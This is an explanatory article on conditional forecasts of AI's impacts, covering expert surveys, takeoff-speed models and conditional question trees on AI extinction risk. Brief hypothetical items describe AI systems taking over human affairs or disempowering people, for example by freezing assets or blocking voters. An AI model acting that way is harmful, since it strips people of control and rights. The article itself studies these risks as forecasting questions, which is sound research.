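# Conditional forecasting of AI's impacts given capability milestones

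## What is a conditional forecast of AI's effects, and why ask for one?

Forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to an economy usually come as a single number, such as a rate of growth in 2030 or a share of jobs lost by 2050. That number depends on what the forecaster believes AI systems will be able to do by that date and what they believe firms, workers and governments will do with them. The number does not show how much each belief contributed, so two people can publish the same growth forecast for opposite reasons, or publish different ones when they may disagree only about AI's capabilities. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists and other forecasters, call such predictions unavoidably joint forecasts of capability and of diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy.

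A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if a stated event occurs. For example, a forecaster might predict how fast US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) would grow if AI surpassed human workers at most tasks by 2030. The stated event here is a capability milestone, a described level of AI ability. In an unconditional forecast, the forecaster assumes nothing about how AI develops and weights each future that seems possible by how likely it looks.

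The law of total probability connects the two. Take a list of AI futures $S_1, S_2, \dots, S_n$ that do not overlap and leave nothing out, so that exactly one of them will happen. For any event $Y$, such as unemployment above 10% in 2030,

$$P(Y) = \sum_i P(S_i)\, P(Y \mid S_i)$$

where the upright bar means "given". In words, the overall probability of $Y$ is a weighted average of its probabilities within each future, and the weights are the probabilities of the futures themselves. The same rule works for a quantity such as growth, $G$, with expected values in place of probabilities:

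$$E[G] = \sum_i P(S_i)\, E[G \mid S_i]$$

The rule holds exactly for means, but surveys mostly ask for medians, for which it holds only roughly. A forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Karger and colleagues still use the rule as a loose check on whether a person's answers are consistent.

### Two forecasters who both expect 3%

Suppose that two forecasters, Ruth and Tom, both expect the US economy to grow by 3% a year around 2030. The numbers are invented.

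| | Probability of advanced AI by 2030 | Growth if it arrives | Growth if it does not | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0.8 × 3.1 + 0.2 × 2.6 = 3.0% |
| Tom | 10% | 12% | 2% | 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.0% |

Ruth thinks advanced AI is likely but will not matter much, while Tom thinks it is unlikely but would have enormous effects. A survey that collected only unconditional forecasts would show them agreeing, but if the milestone were reached, Ruth would raise her forecast by a tenth of a percentage point and Tom would quadruple his.

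Suppose Ruth persuades Tom about the date and nothing else. Tom keeps his two growth figures but adopts her 80%, and his unconditional forecast rises from 3% to 10%. They now agree about the date, but their forecasts, which used to match, differ by seven points. If Tom persuades Ruth instead, her forecast falls only from 3% to 2.65%. Evidence about when AI will arrive can therefore change Tom's forecast much more than Ruth's, which nobody could tell from the two original 3% forecasts.

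Tom expects either 2% or 12%, so his 3% average also describes neither of the worlds he thinks possible. An official planning for the world with advanced AI needs the 12% and some idea of how likely that world is. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about forecasts in government in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They argue that a decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions about how AI's path would differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. Most surveys of AI's effects condition on capability rather than policy, but the argument for breaking up the average is much the same.

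### Timelines, takeoff and economic response

People use "AI forecast" for at least three different things. Timelines are beliefs about when a capability milestone will be reached, so in the notation above they concern $P(S)$, the probability of the condition. Forecasts of capability takeoff assume the milestone has been reached and estimate how fast AI abilities grow afterward. Forecasts of the economic or social response also assume the milestone, but they estimate effects outside the AI laboratory, such as changes in output, jobs or public safety.

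Mixing these up leads people to argue when they don't actually disagree. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045. Both may be right, because firms must deploy a new capability, building it into their products and routines, before it measurably changes the economy. Deployment can be slow, as with factory electrification in the United States, which took two to four decades to show up in sector-wide productivity. It can also be fast, at least on the surface, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Neither precedent is much of a guide to AI systems capable enough to help with their own deployment.

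"Takeoff" has a further ambiguity, because some writers apply it to the economy. Sarma and colleagues compare two well-known definitions. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, counting minutes to days as fast and decades to centuries as slow. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano measured it by economic output. In his slow takeoff, the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, roughly eight times the 2.4% average in the United States over the five years to 2025.

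A forecaster can expect one of the two kinds of takeoff to be fast without expecting the same of the other. Capabilities could advance quickly inside a laboratory that has released little, leaving GDP where it was. Modest capabilities could also spread quickly and change the economy without any leap in what AI can do.

### Who answers

Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, and economists when the economy will change. Each profession knows more about one factor in the formula. A conditional question lets an economist with no particular view on language models forecast the growth that would follow from a described level of AI, while someone else estimates the probability of reaching that level. Karger and colleagues, however, asked every respondent for both parts, so each person's answers can be compared with each other.

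*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of AI researchers' opinions. It was conducted in late 2023 and covered 2,778 people who had published in any of six leading AI journals and conferences the year before. These researchers know the technology and have watched its progress closely. But Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general, and the answers support this warning. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed future years put a 50% chance on human-level AI within 34 years, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put the same chance on it within 17.

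Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, most of whom had published on AI, technological change and growth or taught in highly ranked departments. They also surveyed 52 AI experts, about half of them staff at AI companies and half policy researchers, 401 members of the general public for comparison, and 38 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in some year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Their accuracy in such tournaments persisted over several years, but it is much less clear whether it carries over to economic growth in 2050 under a technology without precedent, since nobody has a track record on questions like that.

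Several of the studies come from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit announced in December 2022. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments produced the first superforecasters, and its original core team included Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Earlier work on forecasting had mostly used well-defined questions that could be answered soon. The founders wanted methods for improbable events, distant outcomes and subjects too complicated for one forecast. Their first plans already included "AI-risk conditional trees", in which experts link a distant danger to nearer events that would make it more or less likely. Much of the money has come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has declared a concern about AI risk. It funded the 2026 survey and, according to its *Forecasting Research Institute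 AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, recommended a further $1,071,000 for a standing panel of AI experts.

### Writing the condition

Anyone who writes a conditional question has to decide what exactly the respondent should assume, and small decisions here change what the answers mean.

One decision in writing a conditional question is whether to include a date in the condition. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "will at some point exist" and then to judge its long-run effect on humanity. HLMI is their term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the condition has no date, a respondent who expects HLMI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2100 are judging very different worlds, so their answers still depend on the timelines that the question was supposed to set aside.

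Karger and colleagues instead fixed their three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid AI progress) at the end of 2030. This has drawbacks too. Reaching a demanding milestone that early implies very fast progress beforehand, so the condition implies a pace of progress as well as a level of capability, and many respondents have to reason about a world they consider improbable. The scenarios also leave progress after 2030 open. AI that made slow progress until 2030 could pass every benchmark of the "rapid" scenario by 2035, and a careful forecaster of growth around 2050 has to allow for that even while assuming the "slow" scenario. The longer the gap between condition and outcome, the more the forecast reflects beliefs about takeoff as well as about the economy's response to AI.

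The question writer must also decide whether to condition on one capability or several. The 2026 scenarios combine research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, a single AI agent can write a prize-worthy novel and negotiate the film contract, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world. Combining capabilities gives forecasters enough information to estimate GDP. But progress may be uneven, and two people who both assume "rapid progress" can picture different mixtures, one with excellent software and clumsy robots, the other with robots in every warehouse. Karger and colleagues told respondents to judge the overall fit, and separately asked them to divide 100 points among the five domains by economic importance, which gives at least some indication of what each person had in mind.

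The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) has narrower conditions. In one, respondents assumed that an AI system had matched the top team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and then estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. That condition is hard to misread, but it specifies only a test score, so forecasters have to infer what else such a system could do and who would have access to it.

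The condition can also specify either what AI can do or how widely it is used. Karger and colleagues told respondents that their scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep it out of use. A capability counts only if some AI system has it about as reliably as human professionals, at a computing cost no higher than a 2025 professional's pay for the same time. Limiting the scenarios to capability makes sense for an economic survey because adoption is a large part of what the economists are asked to predict. A condition stating that companies had already replaced their clerks, for example, would leave little to forecast about clerical employment.

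One condition in the biosecurity study lies further along this path. Respondents assumed that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus. Because this condition describes what people can do with AI, respondents have fewer steps to guess between it and an epidemic, but it would be much harder to verify than a test score.

Respondents may not keep feasibility and adoption separate even when the wording is plain. Grace and colleagues attached the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" to both HLMI, which concerns every task, and the full automation of labor, which concerns every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but did not reach 50% for full automation until 2116. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 69 years to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason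 for the gap, but they suggest that people who thought about occupations may have slipped into predicting adoption. If so, respondents can imagine quite different worlds when given conditions that look equivalent.

Finally, there has to be a way to tell whether the condition has been met, and a measurable test provides a clear one. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the troubleshooting test, a result most participants in the biosecurity study had not expected until after 2030. Forecasts conditional on that result are therefore no longer hypothetical. A randomized trial can also show whether a condition has been met. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what they would think if a repeat of a laboratory-skills trial found that access to language models improved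 performance fivefold.

Each scenario covers five domains, and no single test could settle whether it matches the world of 2030, so Karger and colleagues relied on human judgment. Respondents imagined a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists at the end of 2030 and gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. Their answers therefore reflect uncertainty about both AI and how the experts would vote.

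The exact wording also matters here. In the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys, the corresponding question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. A reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that these percentages do not seem to be probabilities. Someone certain that the vote will split 50% moderate, 30% rapid and 20% slow would answer 30% for "rapid" on the LEAP question and zero on the 2026 one. Only the zero can be used as the weight on rapid progress in the law of total probability.

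## What have AI researchers said would follow human-level AI?

The oldest conditional question about AI is what would happen if machines became as capable as humans. Much of the interest in it comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that such machines could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Writers on AI call this an intelligence explosion. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues in or near the field, and asked them about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

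*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked for probabilities instead. Its survey ran in 2012 and 2013, and later surveys of machine-learning researchers have reused versions of its questions. The last large one was in October 2023, and Sarma and colleagues still treated it as the most recent in early 2026. All the answers therefore predate AI noticeably speeding up programmers at AI companies, and are better evidence of how researchers respond to the question than of what they currently believe.

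### Who answered, and what they assumed

Müller and Bostrom contacted about 550 people and got 170 replies (31%). Of these, 72 came from people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29 from the 100 most cited AI authors and 26 from the Greek AI association. The response rate was 65% among the AGI attendees and 10% among the Greek researchers. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, which probably raised the response rate among attendees.

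They defined HLMI as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They coined the term to avoid associating the questionnaire with any particular camp, as "AGI" or "singularity" might have done. They later thought they should have said what "most" meant.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, and 352 of the 1,634 contacted replied (21%). The survey raised the threshold for HLMI to every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) contacted 2,652 researchers from the same two conferences in late 2019 and received 524 replies (20%). It used a slightly lower threshold, requiring machines to collectively beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Grace and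 colleagues returned to the stricter definition in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses (15%), but each person saw a subset of the questions, so only about 300 people answered each question on the speed of change.

With response rates this low, the non-respondents, who were the majority, might hold different views about AI. In 2016, non-respondents had more citations on average (about 4,500, compared with 2,700 for respondents) but were otherwise similar. In 2019, respondents again had somewhat weaker publication records than non-respondents, and they more often worked in universities. Neither comparison can show whether the two groups' opinions about AI differed.

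| Year asked | AI far above humans within 2 / 30 years of HLMI (medians) | Technology much faster within 2 / 30 years of HLMI (medians) | Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 10% / 75% | not asked | mean 18% |
| 2016 | 10% / 50% | 20% / 80% | median 5% |
| 2019 | none reported | none reported | median 2% |
| 2022 | 10% / 60% | 20% / 80% | median 5%, mean 14% |
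| 2023 | 10% / 60% | 20% / 80% | median 5%, mean 9% |

### How soon would far better machines follow?

Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) "will at some point exist". They then asked how likely it was that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

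The 75% figure depends heavily on who replied. Attendees of the AGI conference, who made up 42% of the sample, gave a median probability of 90% for the thirty-year period, while the most cited authors gave 50%. When Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning authors a similar question in 2016, about AI vastly better than humans at all tasks, the thirty-year median was also 50%. So the apparent fall from 75% to 50% between the two surveys doesn't necessarily mean that researchers became more sceptical.

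The definitions also make the surveys harder to compare. The 2016 question starts from a higher milestone, every task instead of most professions, but it also ends at a higher one, so it's hard to say which survey covered the larger advance. The two-year median was 10% in both surveys, and the middle half of the 2016 answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

### Would technology speed up?

In 2016, Grace and colleagues added a question that Müller and Bostrom had not asked, on the chance of explosive improvement in the world's technology after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, and they were the same in the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

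For the thirty-year window, the typical answer was 80% for explosive technological progress and 50% or 60% for vastly superhuman AI. These answers are consistent, because machines that only match good human researchers, but cost little and can run in large numbers, might greatly speed up technology without being much smarter than people.

In a separate question, respondents rated how likely an argument about accelerating progress was to be "broadly correct". In the version that Grace and colleagues print, AI systems that do nearly all research and development speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. Within five years, this feedback loop could make progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". The median answer was in the 41–60% band in all three surveys. In 2016, 12% of respondents chose the highest band (81–100%), 26% chose the lowest (0–20%), and the rest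 were spread fairly evenly across the bands in between.

Grace and colleagues caption their chart of these answers as the probability that technological progress becomes ten times faster within five years of HLMI. That seems to read too much into the question. The argument is only that the loop *could* have this effect. Someone who doubts that it would might well call the argument more likely right than wrong and still put 20% on an explosion within two years, as the median respondent did.

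### Would it go well?

In every survey, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Müller and Bostrom described "extremely bad" as existential catastrophe, and the later surveys included human extinction as an example.

On average, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 24% chance of an extremely good outcome, 28% of a good one, 17% of a neutral one, 13% of a bad one and 18% of an extremely bad one. The last two add up to the paper's headline figure, a chance of about one in three that the outcome is bad or extremely bad. The average for "extremely bad" also varied by group, from 24% among AGI attendees and 18% at the philosophy conference to 8% among the most cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers. Counting only the last two groups, whose members mostly do technical work, lowers the headline figure to one in five.

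Grace and colleagues instead reported medians of 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to only 80% because the median respondent usually differs from one outcome to another. Medians also don't reflect how extreme the highest answers are, so the 2012–13 mean of 18% and the 2016 median of 5% do not show a 13-point fall. The fairest comparison over time uses the means, which were 18% in 2012–13, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023, although the surveys sampled different kinds of people.

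Zhang and colleagues found the lowest figure, a median of 2% for "extremely bad", among 373 people who answered this question. The other medians were 20% for extremely good, 27% for good, 16% for neutral and 10% for bad. The less strict definition of HLMI probably does not explain the 2%, since some of the 373 had taken the 2016 survey and saw its stricter definition, and their answers were not significantly different overall. The answers as a whole were also not clearly more optimistic than in 2016. On a scale where neutral is 0 and "on balance good" is 1, the average was 0.59, against 0.52 three years earlier, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08). When many people answer 0%, 1%, 5% or 10%, small changes in opinion can move the median from 5% to 2%.

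The 2023 data, with 2,704 answers to this question, best show the spread of opinion. Grace and colleagues found that 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least a 25% chance. Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave extinction or something comparable at least a 5% chance.

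### What the missing date hides

None of these questions specifies a date for HLMI, and respondents' estimates differed by decades. Grace and colleagues found in 2016 that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. A question about the two years after HLMI therefore refers to the late 2040s for the typical member of the first group and the early 2090s for the typical member of the second. Seven of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said they would never put even odds on HLMI, but they had to assume it in the next question.

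The law of total probability shows how beliefs about dates enter the conditional answer. Let $H$ be the arrival of HLMI at some point, $D$ the period in which it arrives and $B$ an extremely bad outcome. Then

$$P(B \mid H) = \sum_d P(D = d \mid H)\; P(B \mid H, D = d)$$

The first factor in each term is a forecast of when HLMI will arrive. Suppose Anna and Joel both think an extremely bad outcome has a 20% chance if HLMI arrives before 2050, when there has been little time to prepare, and a 4% chance if it arrives later. Anna thinks a pre-2050 arrival is 75% likely, so she answers 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 16%. Joel thinks it is 25% likely, so he answers 8%. In a survey, Anna would appear twice as worried about HLMI as Joel, though they agree about how dangerous it would be at any given date. Two people can also give the same answer while disagreeing about both the danger and the date, because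 the differences cancel out.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Between 2022 and 2023, the aggregate date for an even chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. If respondents thought that an early arrival meant a faster takeoff or a worse outcome, their conditional answers should have moved too. But the medians on takeoff did not change, and the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell. Perhaps the date has little effect on most researchers' conditional forecasts, or perhaps people answer questions about "2 years" and "30 years" with familiar round numbers regardless of their views on dates. The survey results can't distinguish between these explanations because no respondent was asked to imagine both an early and a late arrival.

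Adding a date to the condition helps, but only partly. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates about AI, including its probability of catastrophe given AGI by 2070. That condition excludes futures in which AGI arrives in 2100. But it still covers four decades or more, so a person who expects AGI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2065 still picture different worlds.

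Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses conditional pairs, which pose the same outcome question twice, once assuming that an event happens and once assuming that it does not. If the event is "AGI by 2040", forecasters have to estimate how much an early arrival would change the outcome, which researchers were never asked to do in the surveys. The difference between the two answers still has to be interpreted carefully, because the "no" branch includes AGI in 2041, AGI in 2150 and no AGI ever. Asking about several separate periods, such as the 2030s and the 2040s, would reduce this problem but would require more questions and more scenarios for respondents to imagine.

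### Forecasting the gap between milestones

One can also ask researchers directly how long it will take to get from one milestone to the next. That gap can be short or long whenever the first milestone is reached, so the answer is closer to a pure forecast of takeoff speed.

A few older surveys asked when AI would reach several milestones, but not how long it would take to get from one to the next. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and 164 of the 406 people contacted completed the survey (40%). No question told respondents to assume that a milestone had been reached. The closest was a hypothetical about unlimited computing power, which 51% thought would at least double the rate of progress. But the survey did ask when AI systems would collectively be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people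 are paid for, and the median dates for an even chance were 10, 25 and 50 years away. The typical respondent did not necessarily expect the step from 90% to 99% to take 25 years, because the difference between two medians can differ from the median of each person's expected gap.

The difference between the survey's two medians may not be the median gap that respondents expect. Suppose three respondents expect 90% of tasks in 10, 25 and 60 years, and 99% in 50, 30 and 65 years respectively. The medians are 25 and 50 years, as in the survey, but the individual gaps are 40, 5 and 5 years, so the median gap is 5 years. To measure the expected gap, researchers have to ask about it or report each respondent's own difference.

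Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes how the researcher Tom Davidson used a model of AI progress to estimate the time between milestones. He estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. This is very fast compared with the survey estimates, though progress is continuous throughout.

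*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence all arriving within months of each other in 2027. The group defines a superhuman coder as AI that can do the work of 30 times as many coders as an AI company employs, each as good as the company's best coder and working 30 times as fast.

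For each gap between milestones, the scenario's forecasters estimated how long human researchers alone would need to close it, and then how much AI would speed them up. If humans would need four years and AI made research ten times faster on average, the gap would take about five months. The result depends heavily on both guesses, and nobody has observed either quantity for the later milestones.

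In December 2025 the group replaced this with a single model of timelines and takeoff, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts from trends in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and from assumptions about how quickly computing power and research staff will grow. Once AI has automated coding, the speed of takeoff depends mostly on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and picking and interpreting experiments. The modellers have to estimate how much better the top researchers are at this than typical ones, how fast AI improves at it, and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. They say that only some of these values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The model produces a range of possible times to superintelligence, which they define as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive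 tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

A simple calculation shows why the guesses matter so much. Suppose that, once AI does all the research, each doubling of the speedup it provides takes $b$ times as long as the doubling before. If the first takes $T$, then $n$ doublings take

$$T\,(1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{n-1}) = T\,\frac{1-b^n}{1-b} \qquad (b \neq 1)$$

With $b$ below 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and any number of them fits within a total time of $T/(1-b)$. *AI 2027* used a value of about 0.7. If the first doubling took four months, ten doublings would take about 13 months. The new model's median, counting only improvements in research taste, is about 1.2, and at that value the same ten doublings would take almost nine years. The full model is less extreme than this, because growing computing power drives progress even when taste alone would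 not, and because there are presumably limits to how capable an AI can get.

The new model therefore predicted a slower takeoff on the whole, but still allowed for a fast one. AI Futures Project reports that doublings get shorter in 38% of its simulations, and that 17% are at least as aggressive as the old median. Two of the modellers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, also adjusted the model's results using their own judgement. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model ignores AI's effect on designing and making computer hardware. Kokotajlo also shifted some probability towards faster takeoffs, and said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

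Lifland's 60% is far higher than the median answer in the 2023 survey of researchers, which was a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of HLMI. His forecast covers three years instead of two, but it starts from a much lower milestone, since an AI that automates coding may still be worse than people at most other work. The definitions of the endpoint also differ, but hardly by enough to explain a gap this size. It is unclear who is right. The AI Futures forecasters have thought about the question for far longer than most survey respondents, but they are a small group with a shared outlook and a well-known published scenario.

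The model also shows how takeoff speed relates to the arrival date, which undated surveys cannot do. Among the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, AI Futures Project finds that 35% have doublings that shrink faster than in the old model's median case, about twice the share among all simulations. This finding partly reflects the model's assumptions, because some of the same inputs speed up progress before and after the milestone, and the modellers deliberately linked AI's progress in coding to its progress in research taste. Kokotajlo was not convinced. He suspected that a late arrival might bring an even faster takeoff, since the world would have built up vast amounts of computing power by then. If experts disagree about whether early arrival means a faster or a slower takeoff, a question that omits the date leaves out something important.

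The latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), appeared in August 2026. By then there was some evidence about the feedback loop that earlier respondents had to imagine. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later, in April 2026, they estimated 4 times. The forecasters think employees exaggerate, and Kokotajlo's median estimate of the current speedup was 2 times. He estimated that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months. This evidence mostly bears on when AI will automate coding, and the group moved its dates for that slightly earlier.

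The takeoff forecasts moved in the opposite direction. Earlier versions of the model had let each software improvement take effect at once, but a company has to train a new model to benefit from it. Simulating the training runs made very fast takeoffs less likely and takeoff in general somewhat slower. Lifland also raised his estimates of AI's research taste after seeing early results from a forthcoming evaluation, which pushed his forecast towards a faster takeoff. Brendan Halstead, who was publishing his own forecasts for the first time, set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks. He also capped takeoff length at ten, five or two years in most simulations, because the model leaves out AI-designed hardware.

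The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also changed what the forecasts assume. From August 2026, they assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government steps in to slow it down. The group's earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but the forecasters admit that they had not thought much about it and that some of them had assumed there would be none. Their older figures therefore mix conditional and unconditional forecasts, and some of the change between December and August may come from the new condition rather than from new evidence about AI.

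## How are conditional question trees built, and which questions prove informative?

A conditional tree starts with a distant outcome, such as human extinction, and works back to nearer events that would make a forecaster more or less worried about it, whereas the surveys of AI researchers started with a milestone and asked what would follow. The question about the distant outcome is called the ultimate question, and the questions about nearer events are called indicator questions, or cruxes. The tree splits into "yes" and "no" branches at each indicator question, and each path ends with the probability of the outcome given the answers along that path.

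In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. A conditional tree is a simple kind of Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. Experts in other fields often struggle with full Bayesian networks, but the interviewees learned enough about trees in about ten minutes.

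### From an interview to a forecasting question

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They found the experts through their funder and their own contacts, and most were already worried. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The researchers included the three superforecasters, who all gave less than 10%, partly to balance the experts' views.

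Each interview started with the person's own probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that could happen by 2030, had at least a 10% chance, and would raise that probability a lot. After brainstorming, the interviewee picked the best idea or combined several, and said how likely extinction would be if that event happened. The interviewee then did the same for 2050 and 2070, usually producing a series of increasingly strong warning signs. These dates were too late for people who expected fast progress, so the interviewers soon let people choose their own. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

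Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic and improbable events despite the 10% floor. McCaslin and colleagues suspect their interview technique encouraged this, and they regret not asking how likely each event was.

Most of the experts' ideas were too vague for anyone to judge true or false. One expert proposed that "advanced, planning, strategically-aware AI" would exist by 2030, using a definition from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The question writers changed this to whether Carlsmith would say by then that he was at least 90% confident such an AI existed. They sometimes also moved a threshold or dropped a condition so that the answer would not be obvious in advance. The 24 interviews yielded 75 questions.

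Some questions are very specific. The one on "administrative disempowerment" lists five kinds of event, any of which would count if it happened by 2030. In one, AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. In another, they keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Careful forecasts on all 75 questions would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first gave snap judgments, spending about a minute on each. Experts had less time, so five colleagues who knew the experts' views well ranked the questions on their behalf. Partly based on these scores, the researchers kept 11 questions, including two drawn at random from the bottom half as a check. They added two popular AI questions from Metaculus, which made 13.

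The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions. They had already debated AI risk at length with concerned experts in a separate project. Eleven experts also took the survey but answered only three or six questions each, so no question had more than six expert ratings. The survey software flagged answers that were inconsistent with each other. Later, seven of the superforecasters rated ten more questions, two from the interviews and eight from Metaculus and the prediction-market site Manifold.

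### Measuring how informative a question is

Call the ultimate outcome $U$ and the indicator event $c$. Respondents gave three probabilities: $P(U)$, $P(c)$ and $P(U \mid c)$. The law of total probability then fixes what they should believe if the event does not happen:

$$P(U \mid \neg c) = \frac{P(U) - P(c)\,P(U \mid c)}{1 - P(c)}$$

Value of information (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast of $U$. McCaslin and colleagues measure the size of a change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no outcome whose probability moves from $q$ to $p$, it is

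$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The answer to the indicator question can be yes or no, so VOI averages the two possible changes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{VOI} = P(c)\, D\big(P(U \mid c) \,\|\, P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\, D\big(P(U \mid \neg c) \,\|\, P(U)\big)$$

The most informative thing a forecaster could possibly learn is the answer to the ultimate question itself. The VOI of that answer equals the entropy of $U$, a measure of how uncertain the forecaster is now:

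$$H(U) = -P(U)\log_2 P(U) - (1-P(U))\log_2 (1-P(U))$$

Dividing VOI by $H(U)$ gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the indicator question would resolve on average. This share is the study's main score.

Suppose a forecaster gives the ultimate outcome a 10% chance and the indicator event a 20% chance, and would raise the 10% to 30% if the event happened. The futures with the event account for 0.2 × 30 = 6 of the 10 percentage points. The other 4 points belong to the 80% of futures without it, so $P(U \mid \neg c)$ is 4 / 0.8 = 5%. Then

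$$\text{VOI} = 0.2 \times 0.222 + 0.8 \times 0.024 \approx 0.064 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy of a 10% forecast is 0.469 bits, so the question resolves about 13.6% of the uncertainty. This share is low, even though the answer will either triple the forecast or halve it, because the likelier answer, "no", only moves the forecast from 10% to 5%, and a "yes" leaves the forecaster at 30%, still far from certain.

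An event that would change the forecast more can still score lower if it is unlikely. If an event had a 1% chance of happening and would raise the forecast from 10% to 60%, it would resolve about 2.4% of the uncertainty on average, because it almost certainly won't happen.

Using a share of the maximum also makes questions' scores comparable between people who start with very different probabilities. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance has only 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so every question would score near zero for them if measured in bits.

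### Which questions scored highest

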